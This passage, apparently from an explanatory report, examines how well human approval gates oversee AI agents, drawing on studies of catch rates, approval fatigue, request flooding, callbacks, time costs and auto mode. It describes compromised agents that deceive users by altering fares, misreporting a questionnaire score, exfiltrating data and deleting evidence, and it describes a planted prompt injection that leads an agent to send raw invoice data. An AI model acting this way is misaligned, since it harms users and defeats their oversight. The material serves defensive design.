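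The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's and payment company's data.

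Even with better records, it would still be unclear who should pay for a mistake. Wagman points out that no rule determines whether the loss falls on the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company. She suggests assigning it in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. For the ticket on the wrong weekend, that might be the provider if its agent misread a clear date, or the user if the instruction didn't include a date.

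## How often people catch a bad request

In tests, human approvers have refused from about one in seven bad requests to about three in four. The rate depends on what the screen shows them, whether they know that checking is their job, and how often requests are bad. None of these tests involved company staff releasing real payments.

### A permitted email with a forbidden attachment

An approval card can be accurate without showing that the action completes something the user has forbidden, as with the customer list emailed to a contractor. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

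The agent is allowed to read invoices, write files and send email, and the auditor is an approved recipient. Each step is therefore permitted, but the auditor would receive the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

The researchers designed an approval screen that also shows where a file's contents came from. Software that the agent cannot influence records each tool call and keeps a lineage record, which lists the sources behind every file. When the agent writes a new file from *k* inputs, the software applies the rule

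L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ … ∪ L(input *k*)

where L(*x*) is the set of sources behind *x*. The new file inherits the sources of all its inputs, even those from which the agent copied nothing. This can make a harmless file look sensitive, but it prevents a sensitive source from dropping out of the record. In the example, report.csv inherits the raw invoice rows as a source, whatever the agent calls the file.

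The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the file's history next to the exact transfer awaiting approval. It states above the buttons that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It does not label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

The researchers tested the design with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media and gave each of four groups a different screen. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions.

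| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of all events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

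The earlier calculations use the error rates in the last row, a catch rate of about 76% and a false refusal rate of about 14%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by another eight percentage points, but with only 20 people per group, this difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

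The summary did not help approvers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They let through 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The summaries in this experiment were always correct, but in real use the software would have to find the connection itself. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. The researchers also let it block actions on its own, including any it could not evaluate. This reduced the number of attacks in which an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, carried out unauthorized actions from 52 of 120 to 6. The number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 104 of 120 to 100. The software caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with a full event record, but only 51 when the record had gaps. It is unknown whether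 approvers would notice a wrong summary, and a confidently worded one might mislead them more than no summary would.

### Actions the user never asked for

An agent can also overstep its instructions without any attacker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and travel tasks. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

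One group of 34 people had to decide on every action. They let the agent carry out 94.1% of the required actions, but also approved 40.3% of the extra ones. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveler might appreciate. Leaving out that action lowers the approval rate for extra actions to 32.4%. But 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

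Another group of 35 people first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They each received an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the extra actions that reached them. Even counting the actions that their "never" rules blocked, this group stopped only 39.6% of the extra actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on everything.

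This result casts some doubt on the idea that people become more careful when a system asks them less often. People who have written their own rules may feel that the rules already protect them, although the study did not test this explanation. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, because Yan recruited more people for the rules group later.

### An agent that deceives its own user

The participants in both studies knew their job was to approve or refuse actions, but people using an agent are usually trying to get something else done. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people recruited online three of nine realistic tasks each. They did not know that the researchers had compromised the agents. One agent added $10 to a ride company's fare to make a competitor look cheaper. Another misreported the score on a patient's depression questionnaire. A third collected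 personal information from emails, sent it to an attacker and deleted the evidence.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. They compared three kinds of warning.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder next to every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user at suspicious output | 25.0% |

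The 8.6% figure therefore applies to the weakest warning, and the overall rate was 14.1%. Far fewer people could describe what the attack had done, 2.7% with the opening notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. It also reports that 85 participants (28%) noticed an attack, which suggests that the lower percentages are rates per task and that some people noticed an attack in only one of their three tasks.

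The researchers did not show participants a pending action and ask for a decision, so none of these figures measures how often people would catch a bad request at an approval step. Every task also contained an attack, so the study cannot show how often people would suspect an honest agent. The interrupting alert had an advantage as well, because a real system would have to detect the suspicious output before it could alert anyone.

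The alert helped more when people could easily check the output. It raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with invented citations, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the manipulated fares and from 9.3% to 15% for the email theft.

Reminders and alerts also made some people trust the agent more. Participants who missed an attack often reported this, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

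### Checks that cannot find the error

People who check may check the wrong things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to each complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but contained a defect. The programmers failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

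One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The programmers went beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but their checks produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but did not realize what it meant.

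These defects were honest mistakes in code, not attacks. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different choice of defects could have given a very different average. Still, the result suggests that telling approvers what to compare, such as the account number on the invoice and the one in the supplier's record, is more useful than telling them to "review carefully".

Supervising an agent can also narrow what people look at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people worked through 16 web tasks that contained manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or hidden terms. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, on the other eight by watching recordings that they could pause or stop.

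People avoided an average of 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising the AI agent Operator. The paper's text reports an improvement for 14 of the 16 designs, but its figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Operator itself may account for some of the improvement, because the researchers chose it as the agent that best avoided manipulation.

Participants often succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, without recognizing the manipulation. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked, and one had not seen the alternatives. Stopping the agent only when it does something unexpected would be a weak defense against a forged approval, which is meant to make a payment look expected.

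### Catch rates when bad requests are rare

In these experiments, something was wrong far more often than it would be in an accounts department.

| Test | How often something was wrong | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Half of the requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 60% when people decided on every action |
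| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in a third of the tasks | 39% |
| Li and colleagues | Every task | 9% to 25%, depending on the warning |
| Anthropic's test of Claude Code | One request in each session | 14% |

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of rarity. Li and colleagues found low detection rates even though every task contained an attack, probably because their participants were not looking for one. Anthropic's test, described earlier, most closely resembled daily use.

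People probably catch a smaller share of bad requests when bad requests are rare. Someone who sees a violation on every second screen soon learns to look for the next one. But if one payment in 2,000 is unauthorized, an employee who reviews ten payments a day will see a bad one only about once every 200 working days.

Even an approver who never gets tired or careless should refuse less often when bad requests are rare. Let *p* again be the probability that a request is unauthorized, *L* the loss from approving a bad one and *V* the cost of refusing a good one. Refusing then makes sense when

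P(evidence | bad) / P(evidence | good) > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*V* / *L*)

The left side measures how strongly the evidence points to a bad request. In a test where half the requests are bad, (1 − *p*) / *p* is 1. When one request in 2,000 is bad, it is 1,999, so the evidence has to be about 2,000 times stronger to justify a refusal. An odd file name might justify refusing in an experiment but not at work.

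The same reasoning implies that false refusals are also less common in daily use, which affects when a gateway should ask. The earlier example gave a break-even loss of $8,800. If the catch rate fell from 76% to the 13.6% in Anthropic's test and nothing else changed, the break-even loss would rise to about $49,000. If false refusals also fell from 14% to 2%, it would be about $14,000. The 2% is an assumption, but a company that corrects only one rate could set its threshold far too high or too low.

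A company could measure its own catch rate by mixing harmless test requests in with real ones. At one test in 50 requests, someone who reviews ten a day would see about one a week. The tests would also make bad requests seem less rare to the approver. The gateway must never carry out a test request, even if the approver accepts it.

### Repetition

Long before AI agents existed, researchers noticed that people stop reading familiar prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate with little thought. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested during installation. A large 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt found, more encouragingly, that a warning's effect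 depends strongly on its design.

Something similar may be happening when people review code written by agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by the same 400 people, who had repeatedly reviewed such code on GitHub and written 11,429 reviews in total. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

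The reviewers might have approved more because the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. However, they found that the proposed changes had not become smaller, and that approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviewers whose approval rate rose also tended to write fewer comments, which could reflect either declining attention or better code.

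Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that turns a user's past approvals into a permanent permission could therefore keep allowing actions that the user approved only out of fatigue.

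Some users respond to frequent requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request had not made clear what would happen to the files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how common either problem is.

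A visible mistake can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the agent's code had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11, but that figure comes from six people and is weak evidence. The programmers improved more clearly after they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, although practice may explain part of the increase. Approvers rarely get such feedback at work, because they don't hear about a bad payment until someone discovers it.

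Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else look at the work when one person has approved a long series of changes. Neither measure requires proof that the reviewer has become careless.

### Floods of requests

An attacker can also wear people down on purpose. Criminals who have stolen a password sometimes keep triggering login requests on the owner's phone until the owner approves one. Uber reported in September 2022 that an attacker got in this way after a contractor accepted a request. A compromised agent could do the same with approval requests.

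Even an approver who pays equal attention to each request will eventually make a mistake. If the approver misses a share *m* of bad requests and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

With *m* at 24.2%, the chance that at least one bad request is approved is 56% after three attempts and 94% after ten. These figures would be higher for a tired approver and lower for one who became suspicious of the repeated requests.

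Kodathala and colleagues tested floods of requests on a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks differences. Without limits on requests, the attack always succeeded. Their gateway allows one open request per session, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, the attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The formula gives similar success rates for three attempts, at 49% with a miss rate of 20% and 56% with a miss rate of 24.2%. The limits reduce the number of attempts without making the approver better at judging each one.

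A stricter gateway could lock the agent out after one refusal, leaving the attacker a single attempt, but a mistaken refusal would also stop the agent's legitimate work. A compromise would be to send any further request of the same kind to a different approver, along with the earlier refusal, so that the second person knows to be suspicious.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent software packages and could measure floods of approval requests in seven of them. None of the seven limited the number of requests within a run.

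### Whether staff make the callback

A payment callback depends on an extra step that these experiments did not test, which is whether the employee makes the call at all. The share of fraudulent requests that callbacks stop is

share stopped = share of required calls that staff make × share of those calls that expose the fraud

If, hypothetically, staff made 80% of the required calls and 95% of those calls exposed the fraud, callbacks would stop 76% of it. The cases described earlier show how each step can fail. J.P. Morgan's junior employee skipped the call, while the agency in Washington made the call but reached the hackers. Neither these cases nor the FBI's loss totals show how often each failure happens.

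A company could estimate the first factor by comparing changes to suppliers' bank details with its phone system's call log. The forms that employees fill in are weaker evidence, because someone who skips a call can still record that they made it. To estimate the second, the company could send staff realistic test requests, with the supplier's agreement, and count how many they catch.

When an agent prepares payments, a gateway can block each one until the phone system has logged a call to the number on record. This prevents anyone from skipping the call, but not from making it carelessly.

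## What confirmation costs in time and autonomy

A gateway that holds an action until someone confirms it uses some computer time and some of the approver's attention, and it delays the task. The gateway's own checks take a few milliseconds, but the answer may take half an hour or not come until morning. If nobody is available to answer, the agent cannot do some tasks, such as long overnight jobs.

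### Computer time

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built takes a median of 3.5 milliseconds to put an action on hold and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the phone's signature. They measured these times on a laptop and left out network delays and the time the user takes to decide.

A paused agent also takes up memory. The server stores intermediate results for the text the agent's model has already processed, so the model can continue without processing it again. Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, measured the effect on a server running Llama-3.1-70B. When the server kept these results on its graphics processors for 72 paused agents, it completed 41% fewer requests from active agents. When it discarded them, a paused agent took about 0.7 seconds to start responding after approval, instead of 0.07.

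A person who has waited half an hour won't notice another 0.6 seconds. The choice matters mainly to the company that runs the server, which must either use memory to keep earlier work or repeat that work later. Choi and Joshi's method for deciding what to keep let the server complete 23% to 51% more active requests than standard software, though they used artificial waiting times.

### The approver's attention

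On harmless AgentDojo tasks, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway requested approval an average of 0.75 times per task. The average ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four kinds of work in the test set.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* measured how often commercial coding agents asked for confirmation during 112 simple file operations. Codex averaged 0.4 requests per task, Claude Code 0.9, Copilot 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. The test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so a user who approved each request separately would have seen more. The vendors have since replaced the versions tested.

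Decision time depends on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a study of 80 volunteers that also measured decision times and self-rated workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

| What the screen showed | Median decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
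| The details, the user's restriction and a log of all events | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

If an agent does 20 tasks a day and makes 0.75 requests per task, its user gets 15 requests a day. At 33 seconds each, they take about eight minutes. The short description would save about four of those minutes, but the time saved wouldn't justify using it, because people who saw it approved more than twice as many bad requests as those who saw the consequence screen.

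Eight minutes is probably too low an estimate for someone with other work to do. The volunteers only reviewed requests, whereas an interrupted employee also has to get back into their earlier task. If we assume that takes five minutes each time, 15 interruptions a day add another 75 minutes. *LHAW* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, adds that too many questions erode users' confidence in the agent.

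The burden grows with the number of agents. Ten agents with the same workload would produce 150 requests a day, or about 83 minutes of decisions, and 60 agents would take more than eight hours. Decisions may get worse long before that point. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

### Waiting for an answer

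No study cited here measured how long people take to answer an agent's approval requests at work. Choi and Joshi use half an hour as a reference point, because research on email found typical reply times in the tens of minutes, while reviews of agent-written code can take hours.

With a half-hour wait, the average task in the example is delayed by

0.75 × 30 minutes = 22.5 minutes

plus the time the decision itself takes. Over 20 tasks, this adds up to seven and a half hours of waiting, more than 50 times the eight minutes of attention.

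Many businesses can tolerate some delay. In a survey of agents already in use, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no explicit limit. Of the 20 projects covered in its developer interviews, only 5 needed real-time responses. But a business that accepts a delay of minutes may still object to one of half a day.

The earlier decision rule counted only the approver's time as the cost of asking. If an hour's delay costs the company $10, a half-hour wait raises the cost of each question from $3.35 to $8.35. The break-even loss then rises from about $8,800 to about $22,000.

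Waiting for approval delays work the most when nobody is there to answer. If requests occur at random at an average rate of 0.75 per task, about 47% of tasks need no approval (e^−0.75 ≈ 0.47). An agent that works through a list in order and stops at its first request will finish, on average, about one task before it stops for the night.

A long task suffers in the same way. Suppose an agent needs 72 hours of working time and asks for approval every two hours. Left alone, it would finish in three days. With an approver who answers within half an hour around the clock, it would need nearly four. If the approver works from nine to five and clears the overnight request first thing in the morning, the agent gets through four two-hour stretches a day:

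| Agent works | Approver answers |
|---|---|
| 9:00 to 11:00 | 11:30 |
| 11:30 to 13:30 | 14:00 |
| 14:00 to 16:00 | 16:30 |
| 16:30 to 18:30 | 9:00 the next day |

The agent works eight hours a day, so the task takes nine working days. Answering faster during the day would help only a little, because most of the agent's idle time is at night.

### Tasks that users cannot hand over

For some tasks, a long enough delay removes the reason to use an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says one reason for automatic approval is that users cannot start a large task and walk away when a person must approve every file change and command. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at a customer company says work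 across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to folders.

These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, but the limitation is real and also affects quick tasks. An agent that handles phone calls cannot keep a caller on the line for half an hour while waiting for approval, and a cheap air fare may be gone before the traveler wakes up to approve it.

### Users who switch approvals off

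Users can avoid the delay by turning off confirmation requests, but doing so contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In one report, a user turned off the coding agent Cursor's deletion protection so that it could clean up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Part of the increase may come from the default setting at the time, which required approvals until a user changed it. According to Anthropic's later figures, by June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks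 off.

A company may not notice that its approvals have become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent then has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. It recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. An approver who regularly spends two seconds on a screen that others need 33 seconds to judge is probably not reading it.

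In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans, for two main reasons. Users approved nearly every request, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking without reading, and auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Auto mode also lets Claude work longer without stopping. Business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have adopted it first.

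Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the change, but not conclusively, because a model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and they may use manual approval for riskier work.

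### Continuing other work

An agent can set a blocked task aside and start the next one while it waits for approval. In the overnight example, it would then finish about nine of the 20 tasks by morning, instead of one. It would finish about 15 with 0.3 approval requests per task, and only four with 1.6.

This conflicts with the limits that protect approvers from floods of requests. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway allows one open request per session and three per user. Even if each task ran in its own session, only three of the eleven blocked tasks could have a request waiting in the morning. The agent would have to submit requests for the other eight later and wait again. A higher limit would help an uncompromised agent, but it would also give a compromised agent more chances to get a request approved.

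When several requests are waiting, the approver also has to choose which to answer first. Suppose delaying one agent costs $30 an hour, but it has two hours of other work to do. Delaying a second agent costs only $20 an hour, but it can't work until it gets an answer. The approver should answer the second agent first, because waiting costs nothing while the first still has other work.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) used a mathematical model in which each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask a shared human or continue with work that does not depend on it. They proved that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal. They also found that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since the person can answer while the agent works. Their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay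 each other, cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. Most of that evidence comes from simulated groups of three or four tasks.

The model covers missing information, such as a product specification, but not missing permission. An agent can withdraw its question about a specification if it finds the answer in old records, but a note approving a payment may be forged, so an agent that finds one still has to ask the person. Agents that need permission will therefore depend on the person more than those in the model.

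Some work cannot continue while an agent waits for confirmation. For example, an agent waiting for permission to replace a database should not start on changes that assume the new one is in place, because it would have to undo them if permission were refused.

### Time limits and refusal by default

Every request needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. AWS warns that without a time limit, an agent can stall indefinitely. Once the limit passes, the gateway should normally block the action. Approving by default would be dangerous, because an attacker could submit a payment at night and wait for the limit to pass.

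A short time limit turns slow answers into refusals. If answer times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 minutes, one of the patterns that Choi and Joshi simulated, the share of answers that arrive within *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−*t*/30)

Only 6% of responses would arrive within the two-minute limit in CIBA's example, but 86% would arrive within an hour and 98% within two hours. Two minutes may be enough for a customer at a bank counter, but someone in a meeting needs longer to answer an agent's request. A longer limit increases the risk of stale consent, so the gateway should recheck the recipients and files before it acts.

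Refusing an action can be unsafe. If an agent asks at 3 a.m. to disconnect a server that an intruder is using, refusing helps the intruder. A company that wants an agent to handle such emergencies needs someone on call to confirm its requests.

### Batching requests

An approver can also answer requests in batches. Reviewing them every four hours would cut interruptions from 15 a day to two. But requests that arrive evenly during the working day would wait two hours on average instead of half an hour, raising the average delay per task from 22.5 to 90 minutes.

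YoloFS, the experimental file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, keeps an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them at the end. The agent can continue to work with the changes in the meantime, so it doesn't have to wait for review. On the 112 file tasks, this reduced Claude Code's requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate.

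The researchers also gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. After seeing a list of the changed files, Claude undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal changes, so only the user's final review could catch it. The researchers did not test whether users would notice. The method also cannot undo an agent reading a password or sending a message from the computer. YoloFS therefore still asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

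Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that people look harder at one large decision than at many small ones. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the figures do not show that they catch more dangerous actions by reviewing plans. A plan to pay the approved invoices also leaves out the account numbers, which the approver would still need to see before the money moves.

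### Delaying an action so that someone can cancel it

A gateway can announce an action, wait, and carry it out unless someone objects, instead of holding it until someone approves. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. A delay makes reporting more useful because the person notified can still stop the action.

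The two rules have opposite effects when the approver doesn't reply. Suppose the approver looks at 60% of notices in time, catches 76% of bad actions and wrongly refuses 14% of good ones. The 60% is an assumption, and the other rates come from the volunteer study.

| Rule | Bad actions stopped | Good actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until approved | 86% | 52% |
| Delay, then act unless someone cancels | 46% | 92% |

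The delay leaves the agent much more autonomy but stops barely half as many bad actions. It suits actions that are usually harmless or that someone can partly repair, but it offers weak protection for a large payment to a new account.

UK payment law uses delay more selectively, so most payments are unaffected. Banks must normally deliver a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the payer may hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, while it contacts the customer or others such as the police. This gives the bank time to make the equivalent of a callback. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

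Cloud services often delay deletions even when nothing looks suspicious. Amazon's key management service, which stores encryption keys, waits 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, because data encrypted with a deleted key can never be read again. Nobody can use the key during that time, so any program that still needs it stops working while an administrator can still cancel the deletion. A delayed payment gives no such warning, since nothing breaks when money is about to go to the wrong account.

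The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or hide the notice. Secrets Manager, Amazon's service for storing passwords, also has a recovery period of 7 to 30 days, but a caller with permission to delete a secret can skip it. A company would have to block that option for its agent. It should also avoid sending the notice to an inbox the agent manages, because a compromised agent could delete it.

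### Whether high-risk actions should wait for a person

Anthropic argues in its study of agent autonomy that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Its data partly support this. Experienced users used automatic approval more, but they also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session over a few months in 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

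Monitoring works well for code, which a programmer can test and restore. It works less well for wire transfers, which may finish before anyone can interrupt them, and it requires someone to be awake. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions in a sample from Anthropic's business customers as irreversible, so requiring confirmation only for irreversible actions would eliminate most requests. But at that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions overnight would still need confirmation about four times.

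Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires, so people who rarely intervene are least prepared when they have to. This is a direct objection to relying on users to step in. Much of their evidence about lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and may not apply to someone who checks payments. In 2025, Mitchell and other co-authors argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy.

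Mitchell and colleagues also blame routine approval requests for fatigue and do not want more of them. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and help users understand what the agent has done. They also want employers to train approvers, rotate them and keep their skills in practice. Both sides agree that constant requests work badly, but they disagree about how much an agent should do alone until something better exists.

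Many high-risk actions can be delayed with little harm. If an invoice is due on Friday, the company can hold a $48,000 payment to a new account overnight. Confirming the payment takes little more than half a minute of someone's attention and perhaps a phone call, so the case for letting an agent make it unattended is weak, even if the agent is usually right.

Confirmation is most difficult when an action is both urgent and irreversible. An agent that manages investments might want to sell a falling share while its owner is asleep. Nobody can undo the sale, and waiting until morning might cost more than a mistaken sale. The owner can set limits in advance or accept the loss from waiting. A faster gateway or a better approval screen would not help while the owner is asleep.
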